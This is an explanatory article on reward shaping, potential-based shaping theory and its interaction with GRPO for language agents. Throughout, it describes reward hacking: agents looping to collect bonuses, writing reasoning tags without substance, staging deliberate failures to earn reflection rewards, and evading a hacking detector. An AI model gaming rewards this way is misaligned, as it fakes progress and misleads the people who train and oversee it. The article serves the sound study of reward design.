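# Reward shaping from an agent's trajectory and outside observations, and how it can distort what the agent optimises

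## Rewards, and why designers add to them

Reinforcement learning trains a machine to make decisions by trial and error. An agent, which may be a program that steers a robot, plays a game or writes text, acts in an environment and occasionally receives a number, the reward. A training procedure adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Reward shaping means adding extra reward to what the task itself gives. Designers do this because many tasks give reward only on completion, and an agent that has never completed the task has nothing to learn from. The extra reward is meant to guide the agent towards completing the task, but the training procedure treats it like any other reward, so the agent can learn to collect it and neglect the task.

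### A corridor with one reward

In one example, a corridor has two cells, A and B, and an exit G to the right of B. The agent starts in A and moves left or right at each step. Moving left from A leaves it where it is. Reaching G gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. Every other move gives 0.

The state is the agent's situation at a given moment (here, the cell it stands in), and an action is what the agent does there. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action, such as "right in both cells" or "flip a coin". In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and observations in one attempt, such as A, right, B, right, G.

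The return is the sum of the rewards in a trajectory, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. If the rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃, …, the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … With γ = 0.9, the direct walk out of the corridor earns 0 and then 1, so its return is 0.9. An agent that reaches B, steps back to A and then walks out needs four moves, so its return is 0.9³, or about 0.73.

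A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any starting state. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, the optimal policy is to go right in both cells. With γ = 1, the detour does not lower the return, so every policy that is certain to get out eventually is optimal. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1, so a long answer and a short one with the same final score have the same return.

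### Why a reward at the end teaches slowly

A sparse reward comes rarely, often only at the end of an attempt, while a dense reward comes at many or all steps. The corridor's reward is sparse, but this hardly matters with two cells, because an agent that flips a coin at every step gets from A to G in six moves on average. In a corridor of 100 cells, the average is 10,100 moves, and only the last one brings a reward.

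An agent in the long corridor can at least undo a wrong move. In a long calculation, an early mistake can spoil everything after it, and Yang and colleagues point out that the chance of finding a correct solution then falls exponentially with the number of steps. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete 20 steps without error about 12% of the time, and 100 steps about three times in 100,000.

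Even when an agent succeeds, credit assignment, or working out which steps of a trajectory caused its success or failure, remains difficult. The four-move walk above earned 0.73, but that number doesn't show that the step back to A was wasted. Finding that out from rewards would require comparing many walks. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026), a paper on agents that stop too early and guess, cites 1961 work by Marvin Minsky for the point that a reward on the final answer cannot separate helpful steps from harmful ones.

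Trajectories have grown longer, and a single pass or fail has to provide the training signal for the whole of each one. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) puts a single chain of reasoning at about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for an easy mathematics problem and more than 30,000 for some hard competition problems. Models that act in an environment run for anything from 10 to over 100 turns and routinely total 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. In one setup on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

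### The same scheme with text

A language agent is a language model that acts by producing text, which may include commands to tools. The state is its text so far, and the action is its next output, which can be defined at the level of tokens or turns. At the token level, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old text with that token added to the end. At the turn level, the action is a whole response. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) uses the turn level. A response can contain reasoning, a tool call or a final answer, and whatever the tool returns joins the history on which the next response depends.

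*Learning How to Remember* (2026) gives a short example from ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent acts by typing commands. The task is to examine an alarm clock with a desk lamp. The agent goes to a desk, takes the clock, goes to a side table where it finds a lamp, and switches the lamp on, at which point the environment reports that the goal is achieved. An outcome reward is given for the final result, so the agent would receive it only for the fourth command. A process reward is given for individual steps along the way, and the agent might receive some for picking up the clock.

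In the household, unlike the corridor, the agent's text is only a partial record of the true state. The lamp is on the side table before the agent gets there, but nothing in the text shows it. This is why Zhang treats such tasks as partially observed. It matters for shaping because a scorer that reads only the text has the same partial record.

A common way to train language models on such rewards is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The model makes several attempts at the same task. GRPO calculates each attempt's advantage by taking its score, subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those of attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If two attempts out of eight succeed and earn 1, while the rest earn 0,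 each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Because the advantage depends on comparisons within the group, GRPO often uses far more attempts per task than related methods do, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). With an outcome reward, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. In Zhang's example, one wrong tool call at turn 3 and dozens of correct actions after it therefore receive the same penalty. When all eight attempts fail, their scores are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, as *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. If the model solves a task 1% of the time, all eight attempts would fail in about 92% of groups.

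An added reward gives those failed attempts different scores, so learning can start. But when every attempt in a group fails, the added reward alone determines how they rank, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of its size. If one failure in eight gets a bonus of 0.01 and the other seven get nothing, its advantage is about 2.65, the same as a lone success worth 1 would get. A designer may keep a bonus tiny so that the task reward dominates, which works in groups with both successes and failures but not in groups where every attempt fails. Early in training on a hard task, most groups are of the second kind.

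### What designers want, what the task pays, what the agent trains on

The intended objective is what the designers want, whether or not any reward captures it. The task reward, R, is the reward for the task before anyone adds to it. The agent trains on the shaped reward, R + F, where F is the shaping term. For a coding agent, the intended objective might be a repaired program. The task reward might be 1 if the program passes its tests, and the shaping term might be 0.1 each time the agent runs those tests, to encourage checking.

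An agent can pass the tests with a program that is still broken, because the tests are a proxy, a measurable quantity that earns reward in place of the intended objective. This gap between reward and objective exists even without shaping. The designer creates a separate gap by adding a bonus for running the tests, because the agent can collect it over and over without repairing anything.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) includes the second gap in its definition of shaping, in which the agent trains on R + F but is judged on R. This raises two questions for shaping theory: whether a policy that is best for R + F is also best for R, and whether R + F is easier to learn from. Bahrpeyma finds established answers to the first, under stated conditions, but only limited theory on the second, even though faster learning is the reason for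 shaping.

The corridor example shows how the second gap can arise. Suppose the designer adds a bonus each time the agent enters B, since B is on the way out, and keeps γ at 0.9. With a bonus of 0.2, walking straight out returns 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.10. Stepping back and forth between A and B forever returns 0.2 + 0.9² × 0.2 + 0.9⁴ × 0.2 + …, or about 1.05, so leaving is still the better policy. If the designer raises the bonus by just 0.05, to 0.25, walking out returns 1.15 and the endless loop returns about 1.32, so the best policy for the shaped reward never leaves the corridor.

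Under the conditions of the proof, certain shaping terms computed from a potential function (a score for each state) cannot change which policy is optimal. This guarantee covers only the difference between the shaped reward, R + F, and the original reward, R, so it does not fix flaws in R. If the coding agent's tests are poor, the policy that best exploits them remains optimal after shaping.

### Adding, replacing and redistributing

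A designer can also replace the reward instead of adding to it, but Bahrpeyma uses "reward shaping" only for addition. In reward replacement, the designer removes the 1 at the exit and trains the agent on something else, such as an observer's rating of each move. Training from human preferences usually works this way. A reward model, which is a network fitted to people's comparisons of answers, supplies the reward for tasks where nobody can write down an R.

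Redistribution splits the reward of 1 across a successful walk, giving perhaps 0.5 for reaching B and 0.5 for reaching G. The undiscounted total for the attempt stays the same. Relabelling, a related method, changes the goal after the attempt, so that an attempt that got no further than B counts as a success at reaching B. Relabelling does not always preserve the total. Designers can also help the agent without changing the reward, for example by choosing easier tasks first.

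Usage in the field is looser than this. Yang and colleagues use "shaping" to cover modifying a reward as well as augmenting it, and their examples include terms for the length, format and style of an answer. Bahrpeyma presents the finer classes as constructs for a review and does not claim they are standard terms. The narrow sense is still more useful, because the standard proofs of policy invariance (the property that a shaping term leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged) apply directly only to addition. If a new reward has replaced R altogether, it may be unclear which optimal policies to preserve.

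### Where the extra reward comes from

Designers can base a shaping term on the agent's own trajectory, such as its steps, stated reasoning, expressed confidence or past attempts. In *RLVMR*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) have a language agent tag its steps as planning, exploration or reflection. Programmed rules then reward tagged actions that contribute to solving the problem, and training combines these rewards with the reward for the final outcome.

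The other source is observation from outside the agent, by people, checking programs or other models. In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) score each intermediate move in three puzzles with a program that can work out good moves independently. For Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes onto targets, the program searches ahead. For Sudoku it checks the constraints, and for Minesweeper it uses the probabilities of where the mines lie.

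The practical difference is who produces the evidence. A language agent writes its own tags and reasoning, so it can learn to write whatever the rule rewards. Yang and colleagues warn of models that pick up the surface of careful reasoning, such as transition words and logical markers, without the substance. An agent cannot change the rules of Sudoku, but few tasks have a checker as good as Sudoku's. Yuan and colleagues list two limits of their approach: it depends on reliable checkers, and it is difficult to extend to open-ended tasks.

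Many methods mix the two sources. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* takes pieces of the agent's intermediate reasoning from the trajectory and scores them on whether they meet explicit task conditions and are supported by the recorded evidence.

Reward hacking is gaining reward in a way that fails the intended objective. It can happen with a sparse task reward and no shaping, but Yang and colleagues argue that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they give a policy fewer things to exploit, and that every shaping component adds one more. Sparse rewards can still leave a model right for the wrong reasons, and their survey recommends developing shaping and defences against hacking together rather than staying with sparse rewards.

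## When an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. According to *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021), the agent would otherwise have earned a reward only on arrival, so Randløv and Alstrøm added one for riding towards the goal. In the first experiments they did not penalise riding away from it. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to a passage from their paper quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016). It earned reward during the half of each lap that approached the goal and lost none while riding away. Randløv and Alstrøm did eventually solve the task, and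 Bignold and colleagues credit the extra reward with faster learning.

The two-cell corridor has the same fault if the designer rewards progress in the same way. With γ still at 0.9, a bonus of 0.5 for every forward move and no penalty for backward moves, walking straight out returns 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.5 + 1) = 1.85. Stepping back and forth between A and B forever earns 0.5 on every second move, for a return of 0.5 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.63, so the best policy for this shaped reward is to stay in the corridor.

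### Paying for the change in a score

A year after the bicycle paper, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, usually a rough estimate of how promising each state is. When action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, the shaping term is

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

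The added reward F is the discounted potential of the state the agent enters minus the potential of the state it leaves. The theorem holds for Markov decision processes, where the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. In any such process, a policy is optimal for R + F exactly when it is optimal for the original reward R. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2023) trace a similar result to Porteus, who published it in 1975 as "the transformation method".

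In the corridor, let Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 0.5 and Φ(G) = 0.

| Move | Bonus for forward moves | Potential-based term |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 |
| B to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| B to G | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |

A round trip from A to B and back now earns 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0, so repeating it earns nothing. The direct walk out earns 0.45 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.9, the same as without shaping. The agent gets a bonus for entering B, but its next move cancels that bonus whichever way it goes, so even the step through the exit carries a negative shaping term.

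### Why the terms cancel

The proof is short. Over three moves through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted shaping terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so it cancels (a telescoping sum). Over N moves, the sum is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the process never stops, the first term shrinks towards zero as N grows, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a paper on rewards for robots, works through this limit. If the process does stop, the designer has to set the potential of the final state to zero. In both cases only −Φ(s₀) is left, which the agent cannot influence because it depends only on the starting state.

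Every policy's expected return from a given state therefore falls by the same amount. Near-optimal policies stay near-optimal, as Klassen notes, and bad ones stay just as far from optimal. The values of the actions available in a state also all fall by the same amount. In B, moving right is worth 1 and moving left is worth 0.81, assuming the agent then acts optimally. Shaping lowers these values to 0.5 and 0.31, so the gap is still 0.19.

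For γ = 1, Klassen lists two extra conditions that the theorem needs: every policy must eventually reach a final state, and that state must give no further reward. The corridor doesn't meet the first condition, since an agent can stay inside forever. Language agents normally meet it because a limit on tokens or turns ends every attempt.

The proof holds even if the potential is inaccurate. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this when it takes potentials from a model that can misjudge states. But the terms cancel only if the value used as Φ(s′) at the end of one move is also used as Φ(s) at the start of the next. If a program requests a fresh rating each time and gets 0.6 and then 0.4 for the same state, a remainder is left in the sum.

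### Other bonuses may be harmless, but not everywhere

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse that holds without further assumptions about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) restates it: potential shaping is the only additive change to a reward that preserves the optimal policies under arbitrary transition dynamics, meaning under any rules for how actions lead to new states. The paper also extends the result to cases where the designer knows certain things about those rules.

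The reason is easiest to see without discounting. Suppose two routes connect the same two states, and the bonuses along the first add up to 0.3 more than those along the second. In an environment where the task reward is 0.2 higher along the second route, the bonuses make the first route the better choice. A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment must therefore have the same total along every route between two states. The designer can then pick a reference state and define the potential Φ(s) as the total bonus collected on the way from there to s. The bonus for each move is the potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one.

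Other bonuses can be safe in a particular environment. In the corridor, a bonus of 0.2 for entering B left the best policy unchanged, but a bonus of 0.25 did not. To find out whether a bonus is safe, however, the designer has to compare the policies, which amounts to solving the task. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the optimal policies unchanged, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set of transformations that preserve them.

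Small departures from the formula can change which policy is best. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions written by language models, claims no guarantee for its own rewards, partly because they leave out the discount correction, which in the corridor is the γ in front of Φ(s′). If a designer drops the γ and sets Φ(B) to 3, a round trip earns 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.3. Repeating the trip forever returns about 1.58, while walking out returns 3 + 0.9 × (1 − 3) = 1.2. The same study warns that a bonus paid only once cannot accumulate but can still change which trajectory is best. A two-move detour in the corridor lowers the return by 0.17, so a one-time bonus on the detour worth more than that makes the detour optimal.

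### The potential as a first guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows how shaping affects learning. The proof is for Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for each action in each state. After every move, the learner shifts the entry for that state and action towards the reward it received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state.

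Of two such learners, one starts with a table of zeros and receives the potential-based terms. The other receives no shaping, but each entry in its table starts at Φ(s). When both move from A to B in the corridor, the first learner expects 0 and receives 0.45, so its error is 0.45. The second receives nothing, but its entries for B start at 0.5, so its error is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Wiewiora proved by induction that the errors stay equal as long as the two learners have the same experiences. Their tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Any rule that chooses by the differences between estimates, as almost all common rules do, therefore gives both learners the same probabilities for their next action.

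So a potential acts like a first guess at each state's value, which experience gradually corrects. Wiewiora concluded that a designer using a finite table of values could enter the guesses as starting values and skip the shaping. Wiewiora thought shaping might still help when states are continuous.

The ideal guess is the true value of each state under optimal play, though a designer who knew these values would not need to train the agent. In the corridor, Φ(A) = 0.9 and Φ(B) = 1. Both correct moves earn 0 once the exit's reward is included, while stepping back from B earns −0.19 and pushing against the wall in A earns −0.09. Every mistake is penalised immediately, so the agent no longer has to look ahead.

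In practice designers estimate the potential. Klassen describes two examples from Ng and colleagues. In a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds 80% of the time, the potential of a cell is minus its distance from the goal, divided by 0.8. In a second grid, where the agent has to collect four numbered flags in order before it goes to the goal, the potential is −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5. Here n is the number of subgoals the agent has reached and t is an estimate of the steps needed to finish the task. If t is 40, picking up the third flag raises the potential from −20 to −12. The agent cannot gain those 8 points twice, because the state includes the flags it already holds.

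### Potentials that depend on the action

Designers often want to give advice about actions ("turn right here") rather than states. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes an extension called potential-based advice, in which the potential Φ(s, a) scores a state and an action together. *Calculus on MDPs* credits this extension to Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan. It credits another extension, which allows potentials to change over time, to Devlin and Kudenko.

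One common form of the term is γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the agent's next action. The sum telescopes as before, but it now leaves −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the agent's first action. Suppose the designer advises going right in A by setting Φ(A, right) = 0.5 and every other potential to 0. The shaped value of going right falls from 0.9 to 0.4, while the value of going left stays at 0.81. An agent that picks the action with the higher shaped value will go left, against the advice. It has to add the potential back before it chooses, which restores the value of going right to 0.9.

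States and actions are harder to separate for language agents, because an agent's state is the text so far, including everything it has written. *PGPO* (2026), a method for training agents over many turns, stresses that the classical form of shaping uses the potentials of states and rules out an arbitrary bonus for an action. A designer can still attach a bonus to an action through the state, for example by raising the potential of any text that includes the words "let me check". The agent gains the bonus when it writes these words. Unlike an ordinary bonus, this one is cancelled by the end of the attempt, so the phrase earns nothing overall.

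### The end of an episode

The cancellation leaves γᴺΦ(s_N), the discounted potential of the last state. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) showed that this remainder can change which policy is best. In its example, an agent chooses between two final states. One gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. From a start with potential 0, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ. With γ = 0.9 these are 900 and 109, so the agent prefers the state with no reward, as it does for every γ above 10/99.

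With discounting, an added reward can change the best policy even when there is only one exit. If the corridor's designer sets Φ(G) to −2 and leaves Φ(A) at 0, walking out returns 0.9 − 0.81 × 2 = −0.72. Never leaving returns 0, so the agent stays.

Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping term of the last move to zero, but his 2017 paper explains that this fails because the same difference in potentials can occur one step earlier. Setting the potential itself to zero wherever a trajectory stops solves the problem. The last shaping term then cancels whatever the agent gained or lost from the potentials along the way. A state where one trajectory stops can still keep its usual potential in a trajectory that passes through it.

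This matters most when a time limit cuts attempts short, because almost any state can be the last. Suppose a scorer gives a language agent's half-finished work a potential of 0.6, and the agent runs out of turns. If the training code does not reset that potential to zero, the agent keeps credit for looking close to success, and it may earn more reward by staying there than by risking a wrong answer.

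### What happens in GRPO

Suppose a designer uses GRPO with one score per trajectory and adds potential-based terms to that score, without discounting and with a final potential of zero. The terms for each trajectory then add up to −Φ(start). Every trajectory in a group starts from the same prompt, so each receives the same amount, which cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average score.

This is derived from the telescoping sum and the GRPO formula, not taken from any of the papers. *PhysEDA* (2026), a paper on automated electronic design, makes a similar point. Every attempt there starts from an empty layout, and the paper notes that the starting potential is a constant, which the baseline (the amount training subtracts from each return) absorbs.

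In a group of eight attempts with two successes, setting Φ(start) to 0.3 changes the scores from 1 and 0 to 0.7 and −0.3 and lowers the average from 0.25 to −0.05. The successes are still 0.75 above the average and the failures 0.25 below it, so the advantages remain about +1.73 and −0.58. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) explains that some versions of GRPO do not divide by the standard deviation. The shaping has no effect in those versions either, because subtracting the average already removes it.

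If all eight attempts fail, they all score −0.3, and the model still learns nothing from the group. Designers most want a bonus when this happens. In this setting, a bonus that the theorem covers adds the same total to every failed attempt. Any bonus that separates failed attempts, such as a reward for useful tool calls or a penalty for length, has a total that differs between attempts from the same start, so it is not potential-based in the sense the theorem requires. It may still do no harm, but the designer needs some other argument to show that.

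The cancellation also fails if the shaping terms and the agent's return use different discount factors. *Length Value Model* (2026), which derives a potential from a prediction of how much text is still to come, lists a shared discount factor among the assumptions behind the guarantee. If the shaping terms use γ = 0.9 but the training code adds them up undiscounted, each attempt loses an extra 0.1 × Φ(s) for every state between its start and its end. With positive potentials, this is a hidden penalty on long attempts.

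*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a different kind of potential with GRPO: a model's score for a chain of reasoning, with the bare question scored zero. The shaping terms therefore add up to the score of the finished response. The paper adds this score to the reward and claims that the optimal policy is unchanged. The potential-based form alone cannot support that claim, because the final potential is not zero and differs between responses, as in Grześ's example. Suppose two correct responses have reasoning scores of 0.4 and 0.1. Their task rewards are equal, but the shaped reward is higher for the first. This changes the objective, although the designers may want that, since they are trying to improve the reasoning.

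The cancellation also depends on giving every token in an attempt the same credit. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) considers a two-token response in which the potential goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0. The shaping terms are +1 and −1, which sum to zero. If each token receives only its own term, training makes the first token more likely and the second less likely, so the update is not zero.

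The theorem concerns returns, which add a token's reward to all the rewards after it. The first token's return is therefore 1 − 1 = 0. The second token's return is −1, but any other token that ended the response there would have the same return, so a suitable baseline removes it. However, *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that GRPO's baseline, the group average, estimates the value of the initial state only, whereas rewards at each step require an estimate at each state. Some older methods train a second network, a critic, to supply those estimates. *PGPO* instead turns differences in potential directly into a signal for credit assignment. Because these differences enter the advantage and not the reward, the theorem does not automatically cover them.

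### What the theorem does not guarantee

Invariance does not fix a flawed task reward, as with the coding agent and its poor tests. It can also be a drawback when a designer wants the behaviour to change. *Length Value Model* notes that its potential does not directly reward short outputs. A designer who wants shorter answers has to penalise length, which changes the objective.

The theorem does not guarantee faster learning either. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) says that it concerns the fixed point of learning, not the speed of convergence, and warns that a bad potential can slow learning without limit. Suppose the designer of the corridor gets the potentials backwards, with Φ(A) = 0.5 and Φ(B) = 0. The step from A to B now gives an immediate reward of −0.5, while pushing against the wall gives −0.05. In the long run walking out is still better by 0.9, exactly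 as before, but an agent that has never reached the exit sees only the immediate rewards, which favour pushing against the wall. Wiewiora similarly warns that a learner whose initial estimates are below the true values may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal. In deterministic environments, optimistic estimates reduce this to polynomial time.

The theorem also doesn't determine which policy the agent will have when training stops, and real training usually stops before reaching an optimum. Two learners with different potentials try different actions and gather different experience, so they can have different policies after the same number of steps, even though the same policy would be best for both. Implementation can add further differences. Many training methods estimate a state's value partly from their own estimate for the next state. *Policy-Invariant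 Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* argues that invariance carries over to such methods as long as the estimator receives the shaped reward consistently, both during training and when the program computes its targets.

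## Rewarding patterns in a language agent's own trajectory

When every attempt in a GRPO group fails, a potential-based bonus shifts all the scores by the same amount, so the model still learns nothing. Many designers of language agents therefore give up the theorem's guarantee. They reward behaviour that they expect to lead to success, such as planning, exploring or noticing a mistake, and look for it in the agent's own trajectory, which is already recorded. They can then no longer rely on the theorem to settle whether the behaviour leads to success or merely accompanies it, or whether the agent can earn the bonus by producing signs of the behaviour without the behaviour itself.

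### Tagged steps

Zijing Zhang and colleagues designed RLVMR (reinforcement learning with verifiable meta-reasoning rewards) to correct agents that complete tasks inefficiently. Suppose an agent in the simulated household opens the same empty drawer three times before it finds the alarm clock and completes the task. An outcome reward makes all its commands more likely, including the two that needlessly reopened the drawer. Zhang and colleagues call this problem inefficient exploration and argue that it produces brittle agents that fail to generalise.

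RLVMR uses programmed rules to reward steps tagged as planning, exploration or reflection, but a program can reward only what it can check, and planning is the hardest of the three to check. In the household environment, each command returns a line of text. A rule for exploration could require that this text mention a place or object the agent had not seen before. A rule for reflection could require that the previous command failed and the next one works. But no single response shows whether a plan was any good. A rule could reward planning only in successful attempts, but a useless plan in a successful attempt would then receive the same reward as a good one.

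Rules that use the environment's responses are harder to satisfy with words alone than rules that only check for a tag, but an agent could still exploit them. Under the reflection rule just described, it could enter a command that it expects to fail, write a reflection and then enter the right command, earning a bonus for recovering from a deliberate mistake.

RLVMR trains the agent with a policy-gradient method without a critic. RLVMR combines the bonuses with the outcome reward, so one successful attempt can rank above another.

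Zijing Zhang and colleagues published the method at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026. They tested it on ALFWorld, the simulated household, and on ScienceWorld, where an agent carries out science experiments by typing commands. A model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) succeeded on 83.6% of the tasks in the hardest unseen split. The researchers attribute the gains to better reasoning, and report that the agents repeated fewer actions needlessly and recovered better from errors. Those two findings are better evidence of improved reasoning than a count of tags would be, because they concern what the agents did.

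Agents can also do well on these benchmarks without being rewarded for tags. *Unleashing Embodied Task Planning Ability in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports 97.78% on ALFWorld and 79.92% on ScienceWorld for a method that rewards only task completion, partly to reduce reward hacking. The two sets of results come from different setups, so they do not show that rewarding tags hurts performance. Evidence that it helps has to come from comparisons within a single setup.

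Rewarding an agent for visible reasoning steps may reduce exploration, even when the designer intends to encourage it. Zijing Zhang and Boning Zhang report in *When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds* that adding an explicit reasoning stage made an agent's actions less diverse, which they call exploration contraction.

### The model's own uncertainty

Besides the tags an agent chooses to write, its trajectory contains the probabilities that the language model assigned across its whole vocabulary when picking each token. In *SELAUR*, Dengjia Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) turn these probabilities into a measure of uncertainty and add it to the reward of failed attempts. They reason that other choices are worth trying at uncertain steps, and that the model would otherwise learn little from failed attempts.

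SELAUR combines three measures for each token. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, and |V| the vocabulary size.

- Entropy: −Σ p log p / log |V|, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens.
- Least confidence: 1 − p₁.
- Margin: σ((1 − (p₁ − p₂)) / s), where s is a scaling factor and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

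With a vocabulary of only three tokens and s = 1, probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.58, 0.20 and 0.57 on the three measures. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 0.99, 0.60 and 0.71. A weighted sum of the three is the token's uncertainty, and the average over a step's tokens is the step's uncertainty, u_t. The uncertainty of an attempt with T steps is a weighted average in which later steps count for more:

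U = Σ λ^(T−t) u_t / Σ λ^(T−t), with λ between 0 and 1.

A successful attempt keeps its ordinary reward. A failed attempt receives U, and each of its steps receives 0.95 times the step's normalised uncertainty. The factor of 0.95 is meant to keep the reward for failure below the reward for success.

Because the agent maximises its average reward, shaping can favour a less successful agent even when every failure earns less than every success. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure earns a reward equal to the agent's uncertainty. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time and has an uncertainty of 0.1 when it fails has an expected reward of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. An agent that succeeds only 20% of the time but has an uncertainty of 0.5 when it fails has a higher expected reward, 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60.

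Success rates nonetheless went up in the experiments. The strongest baseline was GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also assigns credit to individual steps. With a 7-billion-parameter model, SELAUR reached 96.9% on ALFWorld, compared with 94.5% for GiGPO and 75.0% for GRPO. On WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a request, SELAUR reached 79.7% and GiGPO 79.3%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SELAUR reached 89.1% on ALFWorld and 76.6% on WebShop, compared with 88.3% and 67.6% for GiGPO.

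Three of those four leads are small. The ALFWorld success rates in this comparison are all multiples of 1/128, so if each comes from one pass over 128 tasks, the smaller model's lead there is a single task. The tables give no spread across repeated training runs. Only the nine-point lead on WebShop is large, and a further test makes its cause less clear. Dengjia Zhang and colleagues tried other ways of using uncertainty in the smaller model's reward:

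| Reward scheme | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GiGPO, no use of uncertainty | 88.3% | 67.6% |
| SELAUR: failures gain reward for uncertainty | 89.1% | 76.6% |
| Failures receive negative values, to penalise uncertain or ineffective actions | 85.2% | 75.4% |
| Successes lose reward for uncertainty | 87.5% | 70.3% |

On WebShop, penalising failed attempts produced almost as large a gain as rewarding their uncertainty. Because the two schemes had opposite aims, the gain is hard to attribute to encouraging uncertainty. Both may have helped by giving failed attempts different scores. The choice between reward and penalty did matter on ALFWorld, where the penalty left the agent below the baseline.

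Not all of the measures helped. On WebShop, margin alone gave 63.3% and margin with least confidence gave 65.6%, both below GiGPO, while entropy alone gave 72.7%. The full combination was the best of those tested, but adding a measure did not consistently increase success.

Late in training, SELAUR's agents had higher entropy than those trained with other versions of the reward. Dengjia Zhang and colleagues read this as broader exploration, but an agent that had learned to be less certain to earn the bonus would also have higher entropy, and they ran no test to distinguish the two. This signal is at least harder to inflate than one the agent can trigger by writing a word, because the agent has to spread its probabilities or steer towards texts where it really is unsure. Training also works against inflation, since making the tokens of a rewarded attempt more likely tends to make the model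 more confident about them.

### Whether the pattern brings the success

Designers often consider rewarding a pattern because they see it in successful attempts. Suppose an agent makes 200 attempts at questions that require a document search. In the 100 attempts where it finds the right document, it succeeds 80% of the time and writes a verification step 90% of the time. In the other 100, it succeeds 10% of the time and writes a verification step 20% of the time. Assume that writing the step has no effect on success. Attempts with a verification step still succeed 67% of the time (74 out of 110), compared with 18% for attempts without one (16 out of 90). If a designer then rewards verification steps, the agent will write them in every attempt, but its overall success rate will stay at 45%.

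*Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents* makes this objection to most existing process rewards, which credit steps that look like retrieval, reflection or verification without estimating whether they contribute to success. Its proposed alternative, CVT-RL, deletes or rewrites a step, swaps the evidence or alters a tool's output, then has a frozen copy of the agent finish the task. If the agent does no worse without its verification step, the step gets no credit. In the example above, deleting the step would show that, on average, it contributed nothing.

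Average task success with CVT-RL was 78.9% across question answering over long texts, ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, and web and tool tasks. It was 75.4% for a baseline with the same information and 71.8% for training with the same compute but no causal estimates. The measured hacking rate fell from 7.2% to 3.9%. People who checked the outputs independently found a rate of 4.6%, against 8.1% for the baseline with the same information. Attacks designed to evade the detector raised the rate to 7.1%.

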